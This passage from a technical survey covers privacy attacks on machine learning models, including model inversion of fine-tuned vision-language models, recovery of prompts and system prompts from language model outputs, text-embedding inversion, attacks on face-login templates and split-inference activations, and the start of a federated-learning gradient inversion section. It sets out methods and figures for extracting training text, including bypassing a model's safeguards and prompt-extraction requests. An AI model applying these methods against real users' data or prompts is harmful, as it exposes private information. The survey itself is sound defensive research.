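P(*y* | *t*, G(*w*)) = P(*y*₁ | *t*, G(*w*)) × P(*y*₂ | *t*, G(*w*), *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₘ | *t*, G(*w*), *y*₁ … *y*ₘ₋₁)

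The negative logarithm turns this product into a sum of per-token losses. The attacker knows the name, so they can fill in the correct earlier tokens when computing each loss.

*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of using these losses. Each attack updates the latent vector 70 times. The results are for LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a public vision-language model that the researchers fine-tuned on FaceScrub. The last column shows how often the model gave the right name when shown the final image.

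| Attack | What each update uses | Accepted by Gemini | Model gives the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMI (token-based) | One token's loss, moving to the next token after every update | 44% | 60% to 79% |
| TMI-C (convergent token-based) | One token's loss, finishing with each token before starting the next | 31% | Under 30% |
| SMI (sequence-based) | The average loss over all tokens | 59% | Over 95% |
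| SMI-AW (with adaptive weighting) | A weighted average over all tokens | 61% | Over 95% |

For a seven-token name, TMI cycles through all the tokens ten times. TMI-C uses its first ten updates on the first token and never returns to it, so later updates can undo the early progress. The sequence-based attacks avoid this problem because they base every update on the whole name.

SMI-AW takes account of the fact that some tokens depend on the picture more than others. After "Barack", a language model barely needs a picture to predict "Obama", so the loss for the second name contains little information about the face. The attack estimates this dependence from how much attention each token pays to the image. If αᵢ is the total for token *i*, the weight on its loss is

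βᵢ = αᵢ / (α₁ + … + αₘ)

The attack recomputes the weights at every update, because the attention shifts as the picture changes.

The weighting helps only a little. Nguyen and colleagues ran both sequence-based attacks three times and found that the weighting raised Gemini's acceptance rate from 57.8% to 59.5%, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs. The gain was clearer with the usual evaluation model, from 33.5% to 37.8%.

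The choice of loss mattered much more. With −log P for each token, Gemini accepted only 41% of SMI-AW's pictures. The 61% came from a loss that uses the token's raw score ℓ instead:

−ℓ + λ‖*f* − *f*ᵣ‖²

Here *f* stands for the model's last internal features, and *f*ᵣ for features typical of public photographs. Using the raw score avoids the vanishing gradient that stalls −log P in attacks on classifiers. The second term stops the score from growing without limit.

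### How many of the pictures look like the person?

Nguyen and colleagues attacked four public models after fine-tuning each one to answer "Who is the person in the image?" with one of the 530 names in FaceScrub. They also fine-tuned LLaVA on 1,000 people from CelebA and on photographs of 120 dog breeds. For faces, they used the usual FFHQ generator. For each person, the attack started from the best 16 of 2,000 random faces and kept the eight final images with the lowest average loss under small random changes.

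The usual evaluation model scored the pictures, as did Gemini and workers on Mechanical Turk. Gemini and the workers both judged whether a picture showed the same person (or, for dogs, the same breed) as four real photographs.

| Model | Private photographs | Evaluation model | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | FaceScrub | 37.6% | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | FaceScrub | 25.1% | 55.1% | 53.4% |
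| MiniGPT-v2 | FaceScrub | 14.6% | 47.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | FaceScrub | 13.2% | 32.0% | 54.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | CelebA | 45.3% | 67.1% | 61.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Dogs | 56.2% | 78.1% | 55.4% |

The 61.2% is the main result of the version presented at the CVPR 2026 conference. In an earlier version, posted in August 2025, Nguyen and colleagues reported 75.31% for three models with a different way of weighting the tokens.

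The human verdicts are less convincing than they look. They hardly vary across the four FaceScrub models, although Gemini's acceptance rate for LLaVA is almost twice its rate for Qwen. FaceNet, the face recognition network, also places the Qwen pictures much farther from the real photographs (1.13, against 0.73 for LLaVA). If many workers had answered "yes" about half the time without looking closely, the results would be similar. Mixing in photographs of strangers would have revealed such careless answers, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report doing this. The number of participants in each study equals the number of pictures (4,240 for FaceScrub, or eight pictures for each of 530 people), which suggests that each picture got a single verdict.

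With ordinary classifiers, the evaluation model usually accepted far more pictures than Gemini did, but here it accepted fewer. One likely reason is that a vision-language model has little in common with the evaluation model, so patterns that mislead one don't transfer to the other. The evaluation model also has to match each picture to one person on a list, while Gemini only answers yes or no, so Gemini can accept a vague lookalike that a classifier would match to someone else.

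LLaVA leaks more than the ResNet-18 classifier tested by Ho and colleagues (67% against 28%, as judged by Gemini). But the attack on ResNet-18 used a different loss and selected its images differently. With a generator trained on FFHQ, LOMMA, which introduced the raw-score loss, reached 55% against a CelebA classifier, much closer to LLaVA's 67%. Nobody has yet compared a classifier and a vision-language model under the same attack.

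### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in these tests has the model's weights. All four attacks need gradients, so they don't work in their published form on a service that returns only text.

The exact wording of the question matters little. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with "What is the person's name in the image?" or "Who is the man/woman in the photo?", Gemini's acceptance rate stayed between 59% and 61%. The attacker must still know the exact answer, which is the person's name as the training data recorded it, and that answer must be unique to that person.

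That condition holds here because the researchers trained each model to pick from a closed list of names, which makes it a classifier that answers in words. A hospital might instead train a model to describe scans. Inverting a common answer such as "no sign of pneumonia" would give only a class representative. A long, unusual report might point to one patient, but nobody has tested whether an attacker could recover that patient's scan from it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest medical images for future work.

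The attacker also needs a generator that produces similar images, and the tests don't include a mismatched one. There is also no baseline for how often random faces from the generator would get a "yes".

The CelebA test shows that earlier knowledge of celebrities can't explain most of the attack's success. FaceScrub uses celebrities' real names, and a public vision-language model may already have learned their faces from the web, so some of the leakage may predate the fine-tuning. CelebA has no names, so the researchers gave each person a random invented one, which the model could only have learned to match to a face from the private photographs. The attack still did better on CelebA than on FaceScrub.

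### What a frozen vision encoder implies

Developers of vision-language models often freeze the vision encoder and train only the projector and the language model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the private information must then be in those two parts. The projector and language model learn which embeddings go with which name, as a final layer trained on top of a frozen encoder does, so freezing the encoder doesn't prevent inversion.

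Freezing the encoder may still limit how much detail leaks. If the encoder gives two faces the same embedding, the language model can't learn to tell them apart, and an attacker can't recover the difference. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure this effect, which would require attacking one version of the model with a frozen encoder and another with a trained encoder.

### The test on released models

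Nguyen and colleagues also attacked LLaVA-v1.6-7B and MiniGPT-v2 as released, without further training. They asked each model to name the person in an image and searched for images that made it answer, for example, "Beyoncé" or "George Clooney". The reconstructed faces are recognisable in the examples they chose to show, which appear beside photographs of the same people from the training data.

This comes closest to testing a deployed system, because the researchers had no control over how the models were trained. But they report no success rate, and all the people are famous. A model that can name George Clooney must have learned what he looks like, probably from many photographs, and a picture of him reveals nothing private. The likenesses don't show that an attacker could recover someone who appears in the training data only once. They also don't show which stage of training the face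 came from, since the vision encoder was trained separately on other images.

Gradient inversion may give attackers another route when several parties train a multimodal model together.

### Recovering a prompt from next-token probabilities

The private data in attacks on language models are usually a prompt. This may be a user's message, which can contain personal details, or a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before every conversation. The victim need not appear in the training data.

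A language model's probabilities for the next token depend on all the text so far, including parts that barely affect which token is most likely. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this by replacing one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages. Far beyond the changed word, the probabilities still differed slightly. Most of the remaining information about the earlier text was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which a user never sees.

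To turn this into an attack, they collected 2.33 million prompts and recorded the probabilities that Llama 2, a public language model, gave each possible next token. They cut each list of 32,000 log probabilities into 42 blocks, converted the blocks into embeddings, and trained a second language model to reconstruct the prompt from them. On new prompts of the same kind, this second model recovered 27% word for word from the base version of Llama 2 and 23% from the chat version.

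Many services don't return the full list, but some let users add a bias to a token's score. By searching for the smallest bias *b* that makes token *i* the most likely one, an attacker can compute its log probability as

log *p*ᵢ = log *p*ₘₐₓ − *b*

where *p*ₘₐₓ is the probability of the token that was most likely before. The search takes roughly one query per binary digit of precision, so ten digits for each of 32,000 tokens would take about 320,000 queries.

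Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found that most of these queries are unnecessary. The model computes every token's score from one internal list of numbers *h*, so for any token *i* and a fixed reference token *r*,

log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ᵣ = (**w**ᵢ − **w**ᵣ) · *h*

where **w**ᵢ and **w**ᵣ are the tokens' weights in the last layer. If *h* has *D* numbers, about *D* + 1 probabilities contain all the information in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, that means about 4,600 probabilities instead of 100,277.

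The saving lets an attacker record the probabilities at many steps of the answer. This helps because models tend to echo their prompts as they write. In one example, the attack could recover the word "afraid" from the prompt only when the model wrote "fear". With 64 steps, the attack recovered 51% of the chat model's prompts exactly.

### Recovering a prompt from text alone

Someone who sees only the text of an answer has much less information. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this attacker also has the model's weights. That can happen when several computers each run some of a public model's layers, and the last one sees the answer but not the prompt. The attack trains an encoder to convert the answer into embeddings from which the original model generates the prompt.

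All the results in the table are for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, though the sets of prompts differ.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Prompts | Recovered word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities at one step | Mixed instructions | 23% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities at 64 steps | Mixed instructions | 51% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities at 64 steps | Requests for code | 60% |
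| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities at 64 steps | Conversations unlike the attack's training data | 13% |
| Ye and colleagues | One answer, and the weights | User prompts from eight datasets | 10% |
| Ye and colleagues | Eight answers, and the weights | System prompts | 0.4% |

The last figure amounts to two system prompts out of 500, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated 94% of the recovered system prompts as close to the originals. The gist may be all a competitor needs when a company wants to hide how its assistant works, but an account number in a user's prompt must be recovered exactly to do harm.

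*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) recovers prompts without using probabilities or weights. It trains a language model on reversed text, so that the model predicts the previous token instead of the next one and can work backwards from an answer to the question. Against a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the paper reports an "exact match" of 65% on 100 test prompts. This can't be the share of prompts recovered word for word, because each of those would have an F1 (a measure of token overlap) of 100%, which would put the average F1 at 65% or higher, and it is 64%. The 65% therefore isn't comparable with the table. On answers from Llama 2, the F1 fell to 12%.

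Another approach searches for the prompt directly, without a trained inverter. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested this on a very small model with random prompts of up to three tokens, using the model's weights and different amounts of output. Given 100 tokens of output, the search recovered 17% of the prompts from the text alone, 69% when it also had the score of the top token at each step, and 94% with all the scores. So a service that returns even one score per token reveals far more than one that returns only text. However, recovery fell sharply as prompts got longer. On Qwen-2.5-3B, with all the scores, the search recovered 42% of five-token prompts and no ten-token prompts.

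Hidden activations, the values a network computes between its input and output, reveal even more. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports exact recovery of every 20-token prompt tested on a small model.

Nazir and colleagues note that providers can block the attack that uses many probabilities by removing the bias setting. Newer training also seems to help. The attack recovered 33% of prompts from Llama 3 Instruct, compared with 45% from the chat version of Llama 2 under the same settings. But these models are old and small, and there is no comparable test on a current commercial model.

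An attacker may not need inversion. When Morris and colleagues tested the basic version of Llama 2, the best of 20 requests to reveal the prompt worked for 62% of the code prompts, while their inversion attack worked for 11%. The chat version, which had instructions to keep its prompt secret, never gave an exact copy.

### Reconstructing the text behind a classifier

Attacks that invert a text classifier do aim to recover training data. In *Text Revealer* (2022), Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar adapt the generator attack to transformers that classify text. The generator is GPT-2, an early language model, which the attacker trains on public text from the same domain. Because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, the attack instead adjusts GPT-2's internal values so that the text it generates raises the target model's confidence in the chosen category.

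The result is text that represents a whole class, so inverting a class such as "angry customer review" does not identify any individual. Phrases shared with a private review are evidence of leakage only if they occur more often in the inverted text than in GPT-2's unaided output. A classifier that identifies authors would be a stronger case, because each class corresponds to one person.

### Is it easier to make the model repeat its training data?

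A generative model produces the same kind of data it learned from, so an attacker can collect its output and look for copies of its training data. It is hard to tell which passages are copies. Wang and Luan note that Carlini and colleagues reduced this problem to membership inference in 2021. The attacker generates a large amount of text and then tests which passages the model was probably trained on.

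Inversion searches for an input that explains the model's output, and may produce only a likeness. Extraction can yield a verbatim copy, which is much stronger evidence because a long passage of text almost never matches by chance, while a face can. Extraction also needs only ordinary access to the model, without gradients or auxiliary data.

Researchers have extracted training text from commercial language models. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output training text instead. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with personal contact details. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the opening of a book and kept asking them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry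 Potter novel almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

Image generators memorise training pictures too, though less often. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and generated 500 images from each caption. Among the 175 million results, they found only about a hundred near-copies.

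Extraction is therefore the more likely route to the training data of a deployed model that generates text or images. But a vision-language model that outputs only text may repeat memorised captions or documents and still can't output a training photograph, so an attacker who wants the photographs has to use inversion.

Extraction also gives the attacker less choice of victim. It works best on text and images that occur many times in the training data, such as famous novels, and an attacker who collects whatever the model repeats can't choose whose data appears. An attacker who knows the start of a particular document can prompt the model with it, but a private record that appears only once in the training data may never come out. The inversion attack on a fine-tuned vision-language model starts from a chosen person's name, so it may be the greater concern for a company that fine-tunes a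 model on photographs of its staff or customers and then releases the weights.

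## Can inputs be recovered from stored embeddings and transmitted activations?

Attackers can often recover a user's input if they obtain the model's internal representation of it. Researchers have reconstructed short texts word for word from embeddings, and photographs from the values a device sends to a server. They have also turned the data a face login system stores into pictures that can be used to log in as the user. The table shows what has to leak for each attack to work.

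| What the attacker sees | How the attacker gets it | What else the attacker usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| One embedding per text in a search database | Breaks into the database, or hosts it for the owner | Queries to the encoder, the model that produced the embeddings |
| One embedding per face in a login system | Steals the stored login data | Queries to the face model, and public photographs of other people |
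| The output of a network's first layers for one image | Runs the server that receives it | The weights of those layers, or example images with their outputs |
| A language model's activations for every token of a prompt | Runs one of the computers that share the model's work | The model's weights |

### Correcting a guess until its embedding fits

Companies use text embeddings for search because texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Some send only the embeddings to an outside database service and keep the documents in-house. This protects the documents only if nobody can turn the embeddings back into text.

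Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that an attacker often can. Their attack, vec2text, looks for the text *x* that maximises

cos(φ(*x*), *e*)

where *e* is the stolen embedding, φ is the encoder, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Nobody can try every possible text, so the attacker trains two networks on millions of public texts and their embeddings. The first network makes a guess from *e*, and the attacker runs this guess through the encoder. The second network takes the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two, and writes a corrected text. The attacker repeats the correction up to 50 times. For a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass, the first guess had the wrong birth date and town, and the fourth was right down to the commas.

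The attack depends on using the encoder repeatedly. After 50 corrections, it recovered 52% of 32-token texts exactly, while a version that never re-embedded its guesses recovered 4%. Keeping several candidate texts at each step raised the exact recovery rate to 92%.

The attacker can also use the encoder to check a guess. If its embedding exactly matches the stolen one, the guess is almost certainly the original text, because Morris and colleagues found no sign that different texts share an embedding. An attacker who inverts a face classifier has no comparable test.

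### Longer and less familiar texts

The attack gets much weaker as texts get longer. The table combines results from Morris and colleagues with those of *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, which ran vec2text on newer commercial encoders.

| Text | Encoder | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | GTR-base (public) | 32 tokens | 92% |
| Web passages | OpenAI, older | About 32 tokens | 61% |
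| Web passages | OpenAI, older | About 81 tokens | 8% |
| Clinical notes | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 26% |
| Health-related prompts | OpenAI, newer | 60–80 characters | 47% |
| General prompts | OpenAI, newer | 60–80 characters | 25% |
| Wikipedia | OpenAI, newer | 60–80 characters | 14% |
| Computer code | OpenAI, newer | 60–80 characters | 10% |

The test behind the last four rows allowed only five corrections and kept one candidate at a time, so those rows don't show that newer encoders are safer. In the same test, the newer OpenAI encoder leaked more than GTR-base in every category, including 47% against 15% for health-related prompts. Those prompts may have been easy to recover because many follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…", which the attack can partly guess.

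An inexact reconstruction can still do harm. In the clinical notes, where invented names replaced the real ones, vec2text recovered 89% of full names, compared with 11% for its first guess before correction. But Morris and colleagues cut each note to 32 tokens and used only notes that contained a name. Real databases often embed passages of hundreds of tokens, and the researchers tested none longer than 128. On 128-token news passages, the reconstructions shared about half their words with the original, compared with a third for the uncorrected guesses.

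*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the original experiments and got similar scores on texts like those the attack had trained on.

### Attacks that need less from the encoder

Vec2text needs millions of texts paired with their embeddings, which are easy to get when the encoder is a public service. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding five million passages through OpenAI would have cost $35 in 2023. Training the two networks for the newer OpenAI encoder took about 62 hours on five GPUs. Attacks that need fewer pairs therefore matter most when the encoder is private or its owner watches for unusual use.

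Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, do without training or leaked pairs. Their attacker has a small language model and an ordinary encoder of their own, and builds the text one token at a time:

1. The language model proposes a varied set of next tokens.
2. The attacker embeds each candidate sentence with their own encoder and uses a linear map *W* to predict what the victim's encoder would produce.
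3. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the victim's encoder.
4. The attacker uses the answers to improve *W*, scores all the candidates again and keeps the best.

The improved map is

*W* = (*E*ᵀ*E* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *E*ᵀ*V*

where the rows of *E* are the attacker's embeddings of the sentences sent so far, the rows of *V* are the victim's embeddings of the same sentences, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ keeps the map from fitting a few examples too closely. The score combines how likely the language model finds the token with how close the predicted embedding is to the stolen one. The closeness counts for more as *W* becomes more accurate.

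On web passages embedded with the newer OpenAI encoder, Zero2Text scored 38 out of 100 for word overlap, and vec2text scored 11. However, Kim and colleagues gave vec2text only 1,000 training pairs from another kind of text. The comparison shows which attack works better on a small budget, but it is weak evidence of how vec2text would perform with the $35 budget. Even with an overlap of 38, most of the text is wrong or missing. Zero2Text's advantage is that it did about as well on medical abstracts (36) without any medical training data.

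Zero2Text still has to query the victim's encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) finds that every reconstruction attack it lists needs either such access or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) uses leaked pairs to train a surrogate encoder. In *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026), the attacker needs only the embedding once the attack model is ready, because the model fills in the text without re-embedding its guesses.

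An attacker who can't query the encoder and has no pairs of texts and embeddings from it might first translate the stolen embeddings into those of a familiar encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which learns to do this without any text that both encoders have embedded. It is trained so that an embedding translated there and back matches the original, and so that translated embeddings resemble real ones. The attacker could then use an inversion model built for the familiar encoder. Training the translator requires a collection of stolen embeddings, and translation errors would make the text harder to recover.

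### Does noise protect text embeddings?

A small amount of noise stops an attacker who doesn't expect it. Morris and colleagues added random noise to each of the 768 numbers in a GTR embedding, which is a vector of length 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per number, or a total length of about 0.28, lowered search quality by 2% but cut the attack's BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences, from 80 to 10. With ten times as much noise, search stopped working too.

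The attack had been trained only on clean embeddings. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a better-prepared attacker, who trains one network to remove the noise and another to turn the cleaned embedding into text, then trains them together. Kim and colleagues also report that standard defences, including differential privacy, do not effectively stop Zero2Text.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026), however, tested a system that merges every four tokens into one embedding and then adds noise. An attacker with query access to the encoder recovered no meaningful wording, even with an attack that compared the text block by block. The attack was general-purpose, though, and one trained on the system's own noisy output might do better.

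### Faces that log in

A face login system stores an embedding of the user's face, often called a template, and later accepts any photograph whose embedding is close enough to the stored one. Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, assume that an attacker steals everything the system stores, can query the face model, and has public photographs of other people. An attack succeeds if the attacker can use the reconstructed picture to log in as the enrolled user.

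A picture that fools a login system, rather than just an evaluation model, lets an attacker into the account. But acceptance doesn't prove that the picture looks like the user, and Prabhakar and colleagues found that some accepted pictures didn't. They also gave the 64-by-64-pixel pictures directly to the model, while a real attacker would have to get one past a camera and any check for a live face. They cite reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed photograph can unlock many phones.

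Encrypting the templates wouldn't help in this threat model, because the thief would get the key too. Websites protect passwords by storing a hash, a scrambled value that is hard to reverse. Ordinary hashing doesn't work for faces, because hashes match only if the inputs are identical, and no two photographs of a face are identical. A fuzzy extractor is a cryptographic method designed to turn slightly different inputs into the same secret.

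The Facial-FE scheme rounds the embedding to the nearest point of a regular grid and stores the offset along with a hash. Suppose the grid points are multiples of 10 and one number in the embedding is 23. The nearest point is 20, so the system stores the offset −3. If the number is 24 at the next login, adding the offset gives 21, which rounds to 20, and subtracting the offset restores the original 23. But a thief who obtains the offset learns that the number ends in 3.

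Prabhakar and colleagues exploited this leak with PIPE, an attack that trains a diffusion model to generate faces from such offsets. The table gives results on CelebA for the face recognition network FaceNet. Facial-FE comes with two kinds of grid, E8 and Leech.

| Stored data | A random stranger logs in | The reconstruction logs in |
|---|---|---|
| Plain embedding | 0.9% | 100% |
| Facial-FE, E8 grid | 12.3% | 99.6% |
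| Facial-FE, Leech grid | 3.0% | 72.9% |
| Facial-FE, Leech grid, randomised | 3.0% | 73.8% |
| Snapper-FE | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The randomised version measures the offset from a random grid point instead of the nearest one. PIPE removes most of the randomness by rounding. If the random grid point is 70, the stored offset is 70 − 23 = 47, which rounds to 50, and 47 − 50 gives −3 again. When Prabhakar and colleagues judged success by the distance between plain embeddings, PIPE succeeded for 66.5% of users, compared with 0.8% for an earlier attack.

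Snapper-FE, the researchers' own defence, stores no offset. It divides the embedding into 21 blocks, rounds each block and stores only the hashes. A login succeeds if at least four hashes match. Snapper-FE accepted genuine users 83.5% of the time, compared with 91.1% for plain embeddings. Taking a majority vote over several photographs raised Snapper-FE's rate to over 92%.

PIPE did no better than chance against Snapper-FE, but a different attack might. Since about 4% of strangers match at least four of the 21 blocks, a stranger's photograph must match a given block at least 0.76% of the time on average (0.04 × 4/21), or about once in 130 photographs. A thief could test public photographs against each block separately, collect the matches, and perhaps assemble enough of the rounded embedding to reconstruct the face. The scheme's security proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the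 chance of guessing a block is below about one in a billion. Prabhakar and colleagues leave measuring that chance on real faces to future work, and suggest hashing several blocks together to make guessing harder.

### When the server is the attacker

In split inference, a device runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. The server can therefore try to recover the input from the activations without breaching anything. *PrivDFS* (2025) explains that computing on encrypted data would protect users better but is too slow for many services.

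*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) assumes that the server's operator also knows the weights of the device's layers, which is plausible when the device runs a public image encoder. The attacker generates the picture with Stable Diffusion. At each denoising step, the attacker estimates the finished picture, runs that estimate through the device's layers and adjusts the picture to bring its activations closer to the ones the server received.

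The table shows how similar the reconstructions are to the originals for a 12-layer CLIP vision transformer. A score of 1 means the two pictures are identical. The earlier attack does not use a trained image generator.

| Device sends the output of | Earlier attack | DRAG | DRAG with a generator trained only on bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Layer 6 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
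| Layer 9 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Layer 12 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

DRAG's advantage over the earlier attack is largest at the last layer. DINOv2, another public encoder, leaked even more at layer 12, with a score of 0.76. But the results come from only 30 images, ten from each of three datasets.

The generator matters more at deeper layers, where the activations contain less detail and it has to fill in more. But at layer 12, a simple network trained to turn activations directly into pictures scored 0.74, higher than DRAG. DRAG's pictures did better on measures designed to match human perception.

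The DISCO defence removes some of the activations' channels. Its strongest setting cut DRAG's score at layer 12 to 0.08, but the score rose to 0.46 when Lei and colleagues made the attack ignore channels with unusually small values.

### Shuffling and dropping parts of the picture

If the network is a vision transformer, the device can send the picture's patch tokens in random order or leave some out, often with little effect on the classifier's output. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) tested whether this protects the picture. Their attacker trains on public images and the activations those images produce.

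Shuffling the tokens lowered an ordinary reconstruction network's average similarity score from 0.70 to 0.25. But each token still carries information about where its patch was in the image. Leggio and colleagues' attack, SARA, first predicts each token's position and puts the tokens back in order. A second network fills in missing tokens, and a third reconstructs the image. When shuffling was the only defense, SARA's reconstructions were about as good as those from unshuffled tokens.

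Lei and colleagues had also tried to restore the token order, but their predictor, which processed each token separately, placed only 21% of tokens correctly at CLIP's last layer. SARA's predictor processes all the tokens together and stayed accurate in deep layers, though Leggio and colleagues tested it on different transformers.

Dropping or merging tokens protected pictures better, but the benefit depended on how the network had been trained. With a transformer trained to classify images, reconstructions became much worse when the device ran more of the layers. With one first trained to fill in hidden patches of photographs, the similarity between reconstructions and originals stayed above 0.5 at every depth tested. That training seems to make the network retain information that an attacker can use to reconstruct the picture.

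Leggio and colleagues' defence removes position information on the device and retrains the device's layers so that the server's answers stay nearly the same. When they retrained SARA against this defence, its score with shuffled tokens stayed below 0.4 for the ordinary classifier. Also training the device's layers to mislead a position predictor reduced the score after eight layers from 0.36 to 0.21, but reduced the classifier's accuracy from 81% to 68%.

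An attacker may not need the device's weights or a large set of examples. *What Your Features Reveal*, presented at the CVPR 2026 conference, describes an attack that learns from a few images and their activations, and reports that it works on convolutional networks and transformers.

### Do a language model's activations determine the prompt?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* makes the strongest claim about activations, that they determine the prompt exactly. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, and their activations are points in a continuous space. If the weights start out random and the developer trains the model in the usual way, the probability that two different prompts produce exactly the same activations is zero. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers contain steps such as normalisation that can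 turn different inputs into the same output, but prompts of a given length produce only finitely many of the possible inputs to those steps.

The proof treats activations as exact numbers, so it doesn't cover a system that rounds them heavily. It also shows only that two prompts have different activations, and the difference may be too small to detect in practice.

To recover the prompt, the attacker needs the model's weights and the activations at every position. Each position's activations depend only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can find the first token by trying every token in the vocabulary, then find the second the same way, and so on. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 640,000 trials, whereas testing whole prompts could take 32,000²⁰.

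The same calculation can give slightly different results each time it runs on a real computer. *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, the company Ritual's account of a similar attack, explains that the attacker must therefore accept near matches. If the matching rule is too loose, several tokens fit, and if it is too strict, none do. Ritual sets the rule using a small set of examples and tries the most likely tokens first, which reduces the search to about 100 tokens per position.

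Length is therefore a much smaller obstacle here than for text embeddings. A stored embedding usually compresses a whole passage into one list of numbers, so the attacker can't confirm one word before moving to the next.

### Comparison with attacks on training data

In some respects, these attacks make more realistic assumptions than attacks on training data. Many companies use the same few encoders, so an attacker can often query or download the right one. The attacker also doesn't need the model to have memorised the victim's data, because an embedding is computed directly from the victim's text or picture, however rare it is. For the same reason, training the encoder with differential privacy doesn't protect the texts or pictures that people later give it.

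The harder requirement is access to the representation. An outsider can attack a published classifier without breaking into anything, but has to steal a text embedding or face template before trying to invert it. Only an insider, such as the server's operator in split inference, receives representations automatically.

A thief who takes the whole database may not need inversion, because many search systems store the text of each document next to its embedding so that they can show it to users. Inversion adds risk when the company keeps the documents somewhere safer than the embeddings, or deletes the documents but keeps the embeddings because it believes they are anonymous.

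## Can training data be recovered from federated learning updates?

Attackers can often recover short texts word for word from federated learning updates. Photographs are much harder to recover from modern networks if the server coordinating the training follows the rules. A server that alters the model can recover far more. In one test, such a server recovered all 2,048 records in a participant's table.

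### How an update reveals a record

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current weights θ to the parties that are training the model together, called clients. Each client works out how the weights should change to fit its own records better, and sends back that change. In the simplest version, FedSGD, client *j* sends one gradient *g*ⱼ, and the server changes the weights to

θ − η (*g*₁ + … + *g*_*c*) / *c*

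where *c* is the number of clients and η is the learning rate. In FedAvg, a widely used alternative, each client takes several training steps and then sends the total change.

A server can recover a record from a gradient by division, as Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *No More Guessing*. Take a neuron that multiplies each input by a weight and adds a bias. When the neuron is active, the gradient for each weight is its input times a number δ, and the gradient for the bias is δ itself. If a patient is 70 years old and δ is 0.5, the server receives 35 for the weight and 0.5 for the bias, and divides them to get 70. If the client averages its gradients over several patients, the same division gives only a weighted average of their ages.

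For photographs and deeper networks, attackers usually search instead. They start from random noise *x*, compute the gradient *g*(*x*) that it would produce, and adjust *x* to minimise

1 − cos(*g*(*x*), *g*\*) + λ R(*x*)

Here *g*\* is the gradient the client sent, and R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The client computed *g*\* from particular records, so a successful attack recovers those records, not just a class representative.

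### What made early attacks easy

Early attacks worked under conditions that few real deployments meet. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that relaxing some of these conditions substantially weakened the attacks.

| Condition | Why it helps the attacker |
|---|---|
| One image per update | The gradient isn't a mixture |
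| Known labels | The attacker only has to find the picture |
| A small, simple network | The gradient depends on the picture in a simpler way |
| Low resolution | There are fewer pixel values to find |
| A barely trained model | Different images produce more distinct gradients |
| One local training step | The attacker knows the weights at which the client computed the gradient |
| Normalisation in inference mode | The network rescales its internal values by fixed amounts |

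Known labels are the least artificial of these, because an attacker can usually work them out if no label occurs twice in the batch.

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the error of a gradient-matching attack. Part of the bound grows with the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of values in each image. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 pixel images multiplies that part by seven, and going from one image to 16 multiplies it by four. The proof assumes that the attacker's objective is bowl-shaped, which isn't true for deep networks, so the bound only suggests a trend.

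The last row of the table concerns batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the current batch's statistics in training mode and stored averages in inference mode. Training mode is harder for the attacker because the rescaling depends on the images the attacker is trying to recover. Clients normally use training mode, so an attack that works only in inference mode is weak evidence that most deployments are vulnerable.

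### Reordering the layers of ResNet18

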